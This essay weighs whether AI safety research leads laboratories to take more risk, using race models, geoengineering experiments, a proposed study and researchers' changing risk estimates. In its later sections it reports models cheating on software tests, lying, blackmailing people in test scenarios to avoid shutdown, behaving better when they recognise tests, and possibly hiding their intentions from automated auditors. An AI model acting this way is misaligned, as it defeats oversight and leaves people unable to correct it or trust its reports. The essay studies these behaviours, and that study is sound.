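Aviation seems to have followed the last column. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements led to accidents by making flying worthwhile. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and by then airlines had little more to gain from recklessness.

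The strength of the effect therefore depends on how much worry about safety is holding a laboratory back. A commenter under the post doubted that laboratories were holding back much, in which case safety work is simply good. The author largely agreed about the present but expected more restraint once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI capabilities development, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Companies that slow down for safety will have more room to speed up when a safety advance arrives.

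Adding false beliefs to the same model does not always make offsetting worse. Suppose that *k* is zero and the laboratory always thinks outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. It chooses twice the capability, and survival drops from 37% to 14%, but extra safety work still leaves survival unchanged. Offsetting gets worse when the laboratory overrates what *additional* work achieves, which is the error that critics of prosaic research have in mind. If it thinks the danger falls with the square of *S*, it quadruples capability when safety work doubles from 1 to 2, so the new work lowers survival from 37% to 14%.

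### Races between companies

Rivals give a leader another reason to turn a safety gain into speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled companies that compete to build a new AI system. Each company buys computing power at a price *r* and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here *X_p* and *X_s* are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety, *B* and *A* are the company's productivity at each, and β and α describe how quickly each grows with computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A company's chance of winning is its share of all the companies' total performance. Its safety *s* is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means four to one, or an 80% chance. The winner gets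 a prize worth 1 if no disaster happens, and every company loses *d* if one does.

When the companies are identical, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Below that threshold, cheaper computing power makes it safer. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a company has 4 to 1 odds (an 80% chance) of avoiding a disaster. A price cut then leads it to double its spending on both purposes. Its odds fall to about 2.8 to 1 (74%) if θ is 2, but rise to about 4.8 to 1 (83%) if θ is 0.5.

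Subsidies can also lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on their size. A large enough subsidy for one company leaves its rivals unable to compete, so that company is free to be careful. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to a company that is somewhat more cautious than its competitors.

Every company in the basic model has accurate beliefs. Jensen and colleagues introduce error separately, by letting one company overestimate *A* and so think safety is cheaper than it is. They tested their claims by computer at many combinations of values but did not prove them, and they had little evidence on how safety grows with computing power. Their result also concerns cheaper computing power, which is not a safety advance, so it applies most directly to a technique that makes capability cheaper as well as safer, as critics say RLHF does.

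A related model by Trager and others does deal with safety breakthroughs. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a case in which everyone learns to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, yet several years later the systems companies deploy are just as risky as before. The post adds that companies probably offset less of a safety gain when they are already close to the best performance they can achieve.

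Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety gain a race would cancel. In the model, three laboratories race through an 18-month period in which AI increasingly automates AI research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and nobody changes speed, the risk falls to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, this response cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

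So Gan finds that the benefit of safety work is only partly offset where the one-laboratory model predicts that such work can backfire. One reason is that these laboratories are already going fast, so by Gan's formula the extra research brings the end of the period forward by only about a month. The numbers are illustrative, and in the model each laboratory keeps the same research share throughout, although a real one could slow down as the danger grew.

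Fudenberg and Koh add that different kinds of safety progress can have opposite effects on whether companies race. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and the risk grows with the gap. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back to let safety catch up when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Research that raises the threshold faster favours holding back, partly because it shortens the wait, while research that makes any given gap less dangerous favours racing.

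Accurate knowledge may not be enough to stop such a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms know the danger but do not sufficiently trust each other to be rational, and they race until disaster strikes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fell behind in a laboratory game were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and attributes this partly to competition rather than to underestimating the risk.

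### Why safety might make the eventual failure worse

In all these models, someone speeds up. Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety work could do harm even if nobody did, because it could delay a failure, which they treat as certain, until AI is more powerful. They exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because the instruments don't become more dangerous over time. They think their argument holds even if safety work would prevent most disasters, since a longer wait for the next disaster gives AI more time to grow powerful. An optimist therefore has to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows.

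Others accept that safety makes the first failure worse but want to count all the consequences. They might argue that a worse failure teaches more, or that AI's benefits outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their own argument applies again to each later rise in AI's power, and that the benefits are too speculative to gamble on. They also consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city. If you can save only the village, the first attack will hit the town and kill far more people, but you should obviously still save the village. They agree, but say that with AI the later disasters are not certain, and an early one might prompt precautions that prevent them.

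That reply shows a weakness in the assumption that a more powerful first failure makes the world worse overall. Refusing the chalk helps the climber only if she stops climbing after a short fall. If she gets up and starts again, she has had an extra fall and may still die later. Withholding safety measures from AI would likewise reduce total harm only if an early, smaller disaster led people to stop or change course, and Cappelen and colleagues offer no evidence that it would.

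They argue that limiting the damage, like hanging a net below the climber, doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, because nets also depend on fallible people and efforts to limit damage can change when failures happen. If the damage from a failure grows steeply with time, moving some failures earlier and others later raises the expected harm, even if the average date stays the same. But they concede that handles on the rock, which would make a fall less likely and also help her slow one, could be a great idea.

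They also mention that safety work could bring dangerous systems sooner, because investors may put in more money if AI seems safe. This would be offsetting if the investors judged the safety correctly, but false confidence if they mistook a safe appearance for real safety.

### When only careful laboratories adopt safety research

A 2026 essay, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, attributes the added risk to uneven adoption instead. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The argument rests on four premises: more capable laboratories improve their systems faster, cautious laboratories develop more slowly than reckless ones, reckless laboratories are more likely to kill everyone, and without strong advocacy and policy work the cautious ones will adopt more of the new safety standards. If these hold, new research slows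 the cautious laboratories, the reckless ones pull ahead, and investment and self-improving AI widen the gap.

The author ranks three futures. Strong research with weak policy is the worst. Weak research with weak policy is better, because careful laboratories fall less far behind and can still win. Strong research with strong policy is best, because regulators make everyone meet the same standards. The author wants more money for lobbying and policy work, preferably without cutting research.

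This is nearly the opposite of offsetting, because the laboratory that adopts a safety technique slows down. It also requires no false beliefs, since a reckless laboratory might find the research convincing but reject it for financial reasons.

Whether total risk rises depends on how far the careful laboratory's chance of leading falls. Suppose that chance starts at 50%, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful laboratory leads and 30% if its reckless rival does. The total risk is then 20%. Now suppose that new research cuts the careful laboratory's risk to 5%. Total risk would rise only if its chance of leading fell below 40%. At 30%, the total would be 22.5%.

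The author says the weakest premise may be that caution slows a laboratory, and lists several ways this could be wrong. Even the worst laboratories might adopt some of the research, safety tests might become cheap, and investors or business customers might prefer careful companies. Gan is also less pessimistic about unilateral caution. When one of the three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk drops from 75% to 57%. However, those laboratories start out equally careful, and if the prize for winning were smaller, the rivals could respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

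### Why a faster release does not prove a mistake

These models show that better safety can increase total risk without any false belief, and that this is most likely when safety concerns keep laboratories well below the speed they would otherwise choose. The models do not show how large the effect is. Depending on the assumptions, offsetting cancels none of a safety gain, about a third of it, or more than all of it, and nobody has measured the quantities that would determine which applies to AI. *Notes on risk compensation* leaves open whether the effect is large for AI and asks readers for any estimates they have seen.

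A faster release also does not show that a leader has misjudged the risk. If the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are at the safety threshold and hold to it, they advance exactly as fast as safety does, so faster safety progress speeds up AI progress with no risk of disaster. In Gan's model, even an industry that set one common pace to maximise its joint profits would speed up when safety research became more productive, and its risk would still fall. This is partly why Dai's argument about legible problems does not depend on leaders being wrong about the problems they can see.

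An investigator would need to know what the laboratory's head believed at the time. If the head of the laboratory that moved from ten deployments to 25 wrote beforehand that the chance of disaster would be about 22%, and independent judges agreed, she knowingly accepted more risk. If she wrote 10%, because she had halved the risk per deployment but forgotten that she was making more of them, she had false confidence. The releases would look identical from outside. A steady pace would not rule out false confidence either, since she might have wanted to go faster but lacked the chips.

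Offsetting can explain greater risk-taking without any false belief mainly when safety has actually improved. A laboratory that speeds up after a successful prosaic result may be trading a real safety gain for speed. A minister who drops a precaution because of an unfinished moonshot has no such gain to trade, so critics who say moonshots breed false confidence have one fewer alternative explanation to rule out.

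## Experiments on whether protection makes people careless

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether news of alignment research makes decision-makers less worried about AI, or less careful with it. The closest developed research is on solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove greenhouse gases, so critics fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions. Researchers usually call this worry moral hazard, though the term properly describes insured people who take less care because the insurer bears the loss. A few recent AI studies are also relevant to some of the steps by which a research result could lead to a riskier decision.

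Solar geoengineering is more like fundamental alignment research than like RLHF, because nobody uses it yet, it might work later, and it could give people an excuse to skip a costly precaution now. The climate experiments are therefore mainly evidence about whether fundamental research breeds false confidence.

### What people do after reading about geoengineering

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, recruited 2,500 Americans online and kept the 2,284 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Everyone read three short texts. Two, on abortion and gene editing, were meant to hide the study's purpose. The third was randomly assigned. One group read an opening about climate change, followed by a description of solar geoengineering that included its risks and benefits. Another read the same opening, followed by a paragraph on ordinary emission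 cuts. The last group read about racism.

Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts. They could keep the money or give it to a climate charity or one of two other charities. They also saw links to real petitions, including one for climate action. Finally, they gave their views on a carbon tax and said whether they planned to cut their own emissions, with a bonus scheme designed to reward honest answers.

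| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about emission cuts | Read about geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Average climate gift, in pence | 3.16 | 3.32 | 3.40 |
| Clicked the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions, from 1 to 5 | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

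The geoengineering group did not differ significantly from the racism group on any outcome. Support for a carbon tax came closest, but the small drop was well short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

A non-significant difference may only mean that a study was too small, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen size. It ruled out a change of more than about five percentage points in the share of people giving to the climate charity, and of more than about 0.2 points in support for the tax. The first limit is loose, because when only 15% of people give, a five-point fall means losing a third of the donors. Their estimate for giving was a rise of 0.6 points with a standard error of 1.7, which makes a fall of more than about three points unlikely, but a three-point fall would still mean losing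 a fifth of the donors.

The choice of comparison group also matters. People who read about geoengineering were less inclined to cut their own emissions than people who read about emission cuts. The difference was significant, although the researchers had not planned the comparison. They argue that the text on emission cuts raised intentions and the geoengineering text did not lower them, because the geoengineering readers had similar intentions to the people who had read about racism. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but in politics one subject often displaces another. If a minister's briefing has room for one page on AI safety, a page about a promised proof may replace a page about audits. She may then be less keen on audits than if she had read about them, even though the page about the proof did not put her off them.

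Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, ran a much larger test with Facebook advertisements for a big American environmental group. About 340,000 users saw an advertisement across three experiments. In the first, some users saw a message about clean technology or climate action, and others saw a similar message about solar geoengineering. Each message invited them to "like" the group's page. About 1.9% did, and mentioning geoengineering made no significant difference in any of the four audiences as a whole.

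The second experiment is harder to reconcile with the paper's title. One advertisement asked people to sign up for a newsletter to support the group's work on reducing emissions. Another described solar geoengineering, told readers not to let it distract them, and made the same request. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after the first message and 0.89% after the second. Other messages about geoengineering, or about removing carbon dioxide from the air, lowered liberal sign-ups by at least a third. Moderates also signed up less, while conservatives showed no clear change.

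Some of these people may have lost interest rather than decided that emission cuts mattered less, because the geoengineering message was longer and explained an unfamiliar technology before making any request. In the third experiment, the same warning about distraction raised likes among moderates from 2.55% to 3.56% and made no significant difference among liberals. Facebook's algorithm also partly influenced who saw which advertisement, although Merk and Wagner split the audience by political leaning to limit this. The newsletter result is a real exception to their overall finding, but it doesn't show what the users believed.

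Earlier experiments also produced conflicting results. In one listed by Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for emission cuts, by an amount that depended on how the text described the technology. In another, information about geoengineering increased support for a carbon tax. A German study found that people became more willing to pay for cutting emissions, and a British one found no effect on willingness to pay taxes. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo suspect that differences in method explain much of this conflict. They checked whether the studies hid their purpose, controlled for the mere mention of climate change, and measured real behaviour. The two earlier studies that did the most of these things found no carelessness among ordinary participants. However, this pattern rests on just five papers and on criteria that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo chose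 themselves.

### Games in which other people's choices matter

In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) gave participants reason to worry about what others would do with solar geoengineering, a worry that someone reading a text alone doesn't have. They put 120 students into groups of three. In each round, every student received 100 units of play money, which counted towards a real payment, and decided how much to invest in preventing a shared disaster. The more the group invested, the less everyone lost.

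From the sixth round on, 57 of the students also played a second stage. After seeing how much the group had invested, they could use a free technology to reduce, but not eliminate, the remaining losses. The best level of the technology varied between players, and too much or too little cost them money. The highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group.

Before the technology arrived, the two sets of students invested almost the same amount, 47.7 and 48.1 units on average. In the later rounds, the students without the technology averaged 32.6 and those with it averaged 41.0, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). Investment fell over time in both sets, as it usually does in such games, so the technology slowed the fall but did not push investment above where it had started. The result is less certain than it would be with 1,800 independent decisions, because the students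 played in only eight sessions and changed partners every round, so people in the same session could influence each other.

Cherry and colleagues think players invested more because they feared that somebody would overuse the technology. Preventing more of the disaster in the first stage gave the other players less reason to turn the technology up. Players did overuse it, choosing an average level of about 78 when the best level for the group was about 62.

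Most alignment research gives nobody a comparable reason for caution. A better way to detect when a model is lying, for example, doesn't threaten the people who hear about it. A company's plan to have its AI systems do its alignment research might give people such a reason, because they could consider the plan dangerous. Regulators who heard about it might then ask for more safeguards. The technology in this game also worked exactly as the instructions said, so if players had become careless, they would have been offsetting a protection they knew they had, without believing anything false.

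Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) studied whether people expect protection to make others careless. In their climate disaster game, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe it, some players acted as citizens and others as policymakers. The option of geoengineering did not make the citizens careless, but the policymakers expected to some extent that it would. Merk and Wagner suggest that, in real politics, policymakers' beliefs about public opinion may matter more than the public's actual reaction.

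People on both sides of the alignment dispute who say that a research programme breeds false confidence usually mean that it gives other people false confidence. They are making the kind of prediction that the policymakers in the game got wrong. One game cannot show that the critics are wrong about AI, and a chief executive has more to gain from relaxing than a player in a study does. But the result is a reason to measure leaders' beliefs directly instead of relying on researchers' guesses about them.

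### Risk and rivalry in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested what people do when they know the risk and have a rival. It analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played as companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

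Players who chose Unsafe and then won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a risk of 5%, 30% or 45%.

The experimenters had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and expected people to be more careful in the 90% group. The two groups chose Unsafe at almost exactly the same rate. Players who responded only to their own expected earnings should have behaved differently at 90%, because in a simplified version of the game with only four strategies, the best response is to open with Unsafe at 60%, but to open with Safe and then copy the rival at 90%. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they would play either.

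The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. It comes from analyses the experimenters devised after their planned comparisons had failed. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a lead no longer made Unsafe less likely. The rival's last move was a more reliable predictor. If the players were level and one had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next.

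None of these patterns shows cause and effect. A player's position in the race depended partly on earlier choices, so players who fell behind may have differed from those who led. Because every player had a rival, the experiment also cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

Even so, the planned comparison matters for both charges, because both assume that beliefs about risk change decisions. The game showed players the risk on screen, and raising its maximum from 60% to 90% made no visible difference. If laboratory heads behaved similarly, correcting their beliefs would not slow them down, and competition would be the more serious problem. The parallel is limited, because players could lose only a small payment and one player's setback hurt no one else. An AI disaster would also hurt people outside the race, and a leader who cared about them might respond more to the risk.

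### Misjudging how aligned a model is

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people know how closely an AI system shares their preferences. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions involving money, such as how much to bet on a gamble. They then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, would choose on average when acting for a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction that came close.

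Participants expected the model to behave much more like people than it did. When they could share 100 tokens with a stranger, they gave 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In a prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better together if both cooperate but each gains by defecting, 57% of participants cooperated. They predicted that the model would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only about 10% of the time. In all nine tasks, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's.

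Participants also projected their own tastes onto the model. Generous people expected it to be generous, and people who liked gambling expected it to take bigger bets. Participants who frequently used AI tools predicted no more accurately than others. In a later experiment, 300 new participants predicted what other people would choose. They projected their own tastes about as strongly as the first group had, but their predictions were much more accurate, presumably because people resemble each other.

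He and colleagues then used a mathematical model to show how a real improvement in alignment could leave a user worse off. Suppose a user can take a cautious default action, which brings a loss of 1, or leave the decision to an AI system, which brings a loss equal to the square of the system's bias. Studying the problem properly would bring a loss of more than 1, so nobody does it. The user notices only half of the bias. If the true bias is 2.2, the user sees 1.1, expects to lose 1.21 by delegating, and takes the default. Developers then reduce the bias to 1.8. The user now sees 0.9, expects to lose 0.81, delegates, and loses 3.24 instead of 1.

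This closely resembles the criticism of prosaic work. The improvement is real, but the user underestimates the remaining error, and the improvement makes it look small enough to ignore. In this example, a bias above 2 does no harm because the user still avoids the system, and below 1 delegating is the right choice. Between 1 and 2, the user delegates even though the default would be better. Someone who judged the bias correctly would keep the default until the bias fell below 1, so the loss at 1.8 comes entirely from a false belief.

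He and colleagues did not test this part of their argument on people. Participants in their experiment overestimated how closely one model matched human choices, but the experiment doesn't show that they delegated more as models improved. Their mistake was about how generously a chatbot shares tokens, which also doesn't show whether the head of a laboratory underestimates the chance of a catastrophe.

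*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about whether AI systems might one day have feelings and perceptions. Among those who answered the question about safeguards, 68% of researchers and 85% of the public agreed that developers should start putting them in place now. The question did not specify which harms the safeguards should prevent, and the answers cannot show whether people would become less careful once safeguards were in place.

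### From the public to a few leaders

The same survey gives a reason not to treat the public as a substitute for experts. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the public's and researchers' forecasts of when AI systems would have subjective experience. But 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. People with similar expectations can want different policies, so an experiment on the public might correctly predict how leaders' beliefs would change but not what they would decide.

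Expertise may make people less likely to relax. In a footnote, Merk and Wagner mention a 2019 survey by Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz in which laypeople became less committed to emission cuts in response to geoengineering, but climate engineering experts did not. If laboratory heads resemble those experts, studies of the public may exaggerate the danger. However, a laboratory head may gain an enormous amount from believing that a model is safe enough to release, while a climate expert does not become rich if geoengineering works. None of the geoengineering experiments gave participants a comparable reason to deceive themselves.

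Leaders also receive information differently from participants in the climate studies, who read one balanced text or saw one advertisement. A laboratory head hears about safety work every week, from employees whose careers may depend on it and who know what their employer hopes to hear. Repetition and pressure could gradually produce a confidence that a single text would not. Familiarity could also have the opposite effect, because someone who has watched several promising techniques fail may give little weight to the next one.

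An average can also hide large changes in a few people. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo put the upper limit on a change in support for a carbon tax at about 0.15 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) If a tenth of the readers had lowered their support by a full standard deviation and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.1, and the study would still have counted as evidence of no meaningful effect. Such a small minority may not matter much in public opinion, but it could among the heads of five laboratories, because any one of them could release a dangerous system.

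Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo accept that their results may be less relevant to readers who care mainly about decision-makers. They point out that politicians often respond to the public, which would hold back a careless minister if voters stayed careful. Voters have less influence over a private company's decision to train or release a model, at least where the law leaves that decision to the company.

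Taken together, the climate experiments make it unlikely that merely hearing about a possible technical solution makes most people much more careless. This is evidence against the simplest objection to moonshots, that hope alone makes people careless. It is much weaker evidence against the objection that a research programme gives a few powerful people the reason they want for delaying precautions. The AI studies suggest that people can overrate how closely a model matches human choices, and that rivalry may matter more than the size of a known risk, but no participant in either study had to judge a piece of alignment research.

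### The missing experiment

An experiment on the two charges could take much of its design from these studies. Participants would read about an AI system and estimate the chance that it would cause serious harm within five years of release. They would then receive one of three summaries, chosen at random:

- a successful prosaic result, such as a training method that stopped a model from deceiving its testers
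- a fundamental result, such as a proof that a certain kind of AI agent will accept correction
- a piece of AI news that has nothing to do with safety

Afterwards they would repeat their estimate and decide whether to release the system immediately, release it with restrictions, or delay it.

The summaries should be equally long, clear and impressive, and independent readers could check this in advance. The experimenters would also need several examples of each kind, or the result might depend on the reputation of one well-known paper. Many AI researchers know about the dispute between the two approaches, so the study should include texts and questions on other subjects, such as copyright or chip supply, to hide its purpose.

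Critics of moonshots object mostly to their promises, so a fourth group could read that a government has funded a programme intended to deliver a general method of proof in four years. If people relaxed after reading about the programme but not after reading the proof, the promise would have reassured them. The release question could also include the option of an outside audit, to test whether anyone skips a precaution now because they expect a proof later.

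To distinguish false confidence from justified relief, a separate panel would need to study the full evidence and judge how far the estimate should move. Any further drop among the participants would count as false confidence. The panel would probably split into the familiar camps, so the experimenters should report the result by each camp's standards. As a check that doesn't depend on the panel, they could also give some participants a version in which the same test failed, to see whether estimates rise after a failure as well as fall after a success.

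The experimenters could also tell half the participants that a rival company is about to release a similar system. If the research summaries changed people's estimates in both groups but changed release choices only in the group not told of a rival, false confidence would exist, but its effect on release choices would depend on competition.

Size is the main obstacle. Suppose the experimenters want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is

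n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Three groups would need nearly 1,200 people in total, and the extra groups would raise that number. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations would be six percentage points if people's estimates had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is typical of the researchers' forecasts that Dreksler and colleagues collected.

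Recruiting nearly 1,200 AI researchers would be hard but possible. Dreksler and colleagues offered $50 and got answers from 6.2% of the people who received their invitation. At that rate, the experimenters would have to reach about 19,000 researchers. There aren't that many top decision-makers. If sixty took part, with twenty in each group, the study could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations, or 27 points. Using each person's first estimate as a baseline would reduce the number of people needed to about 200 per group if first and second estimates had a correlation of 0.7, but that is still far more than the number of people who run leading laboratories or could stop them.

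With so few leaders, it would make more sense to ask each of them many questions. A laboratory head could judge twenty imaginary systems, with descriptions that randomly varied whether the model had passed a particular test, whether a theoretical programme was under way, and how close a rival was to release. Comparing one person's answers would show how much weight that person gave to each fact. Sixty leaders would provide 1,200 judgements, although these would carry less information than judgements from 1,200 different people.

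The answers would have to stay confidential, because a leader who expected them to be published might choose caution every time. Even a confidential answer could be misleading, because delaying an imaginary system doesn't put the company's lead at risk the way delaying a real one could.

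## Stated risk estimates before and after alignment results

Several alignment researchers have said publicly how worried they are about AI, and have changed or defended their view after studying newer models. Unlike participants in an experiment with imaginary systems, they were judging real ones, and most gave their reasons. But the evidence they saw was not randomly assigned, and much else happened between their statements.

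### Leike and Hubinger

Jan Leike leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls being nervous enough in 2025 to write an internal memo. AI companies were expanding their use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and the early results were worrying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of the models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. By January 2026, Leike thought the memo had held up poorly, and he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

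Leike's main evidence was automated auditing. Researchers give one AI model, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor tries to provoke a target model into misbehaving, and a third model judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than the Claude models from that May, and Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. Leike adds that some fairly simple training data cut "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmail, to almost zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

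A model that recognises a test might behave well only during tests. Leike's team found that one dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and removed it. The model then noticed tests less often and misbehaved less, so Leike thinks this awareness explains little of the improvement. Still, he calls the audits very imperfect. The auditor, the judge and the target are all language models, and a blind spot they share would not show up in the audit score.

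Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger had reached a gloomier conclusion a few weeks earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he thanks Leike for his comments. Hubinger also considers current models pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried because he thinks researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still follow what a model does and spot its faults. When models have been misaligned, they have usually written their bad intentions into their visible reasoning, and researchers could bring out the behaviour with invented scenarios. A more capable model might hide both its intentions and its behaviour.

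Hubinger is unusual in having estimated the probability of separate dangers and later revisited his estimates. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that training on text alone would produce a catastrophic problem, and a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would favour a misaligned "persona", one of the characters a model can play. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which reward a system for gaining money and influence. Almost two years later he lowered the first estimate to 1–5% and gave no new figures for the others. He still considered training on long real-world tasks the most serious danger, and thought companies had not yet done enough of it to test his concern.

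If the three dangers were independent and the other two figures had stayed the same, the midpoints of his ranges would give a 37% chance of at least one catastrophe before the revision and 34% after it. Such a small change makes sense because he had never ranked this danger highly, and the new evidence supported what he already mostly believed. He had argued in 2023 that training on text would probably produce a system that predicts text, without goals of its own, and larger models bore this out.

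Leike and Hubinger disagree less than their essays' titles might suggest. Leike also calls the alignment of superhuman systems an unsolved problem, and says researchers are still working "on easy mode". He is more hopeful because he thinks people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves, only to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. Since this is their own field, they should be able to check its work. Hubinger thinks this plan is very good but incomplete, because the automated researcher itself must be aligned, people may still have to do much of the hardest work, and a race could leave too little time at the end.

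They also had slightly different evidence. Hubinger wrote the internal version of his essay about a month before he published it, so he may not have had all the results for Opus 4.5. Leike could also cite OpenAI's later GPT-5.2. But new audit scores would probably not have settled the matter, because Hubinger mainly doubts how much such scores can show about stronger systems.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, took a position between them in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). He writes that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He rejects the view that current alignment is good enough for AI systems to take over alignment research. Another short essay, *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, points out that much of people's trust in today's models rests on the models being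 too weak to seize power if they tried. That trust should shrink as capability grows, even if audit scores are good.

### Dalrymple's change of mind

Until 2026 David Dalrymple, who writes as "davidad", ran Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that funds research on proofs of safety. Transformer reported that his extinction estimate fell from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Dalrymple mentions the lower figure in a conversation from that month, Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), where he calls a 5–8% risk unacceptable and worth more effort to reduce. By July he put it below 5%, in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). The episode's introduction, which an AI model wrote, puts his 2022 estimate between 70% and 79%.

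Dalrymple's views had already reversed once. In 2012 he was not worried about AI, because he expected powerful minds to come to value something like sophistication. After the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, he concluded that a machine could acquire dangerous strategic skill without wisdom. He now thinks this is possible but that companies have taken a safer route. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals, and he believes this gives them a good enough grasp of human values that further self-improvement would probably make them better.

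He reached this view mostly by talking to models. He has long asked each new model a private question to test whether it was becoming wise. He thought o3 failed badly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 began to give good answers. In Dalrymple and Alfour's *Dialogue* (2026), he says that existing benchmarks capture this quality poorly, and that a person with more than a thousand hours of experience can judge it fairly well in about two hours. He acknowledges that models still often try to deceive their users.

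Gabriel Alfour, the sceptic in that exchange, thinks the answers people draw out of a chatbot reflect their own psychology. He argues that people's associations and tastes also adapt to whatever they spend time with, and that intelligence gives no protection. He had expected long conversations with models to restore Dalrymple's old confidence. Dalrymple had already acknowledged that his account should make some people suspicious, including his 2024 self. He recommends that some people avoid talking to models, in case the models are influencing everyone else.

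Ivan Vendrov (2026) thought that either the models had fooled Dalrymple, one of the people who best understood the danger, or Dalrymple was right and technical alignment was basically solved. One person who replied suggested another possibility, that people who spend a lot of time with something often grow to love it and play down its faults, without anyone manipulating them. Another could not see how conversations with today's systems could provide enough evidence about systems built quite differently. Dalrymple could therefore be right about the models he has talked to but wrong about later ones.

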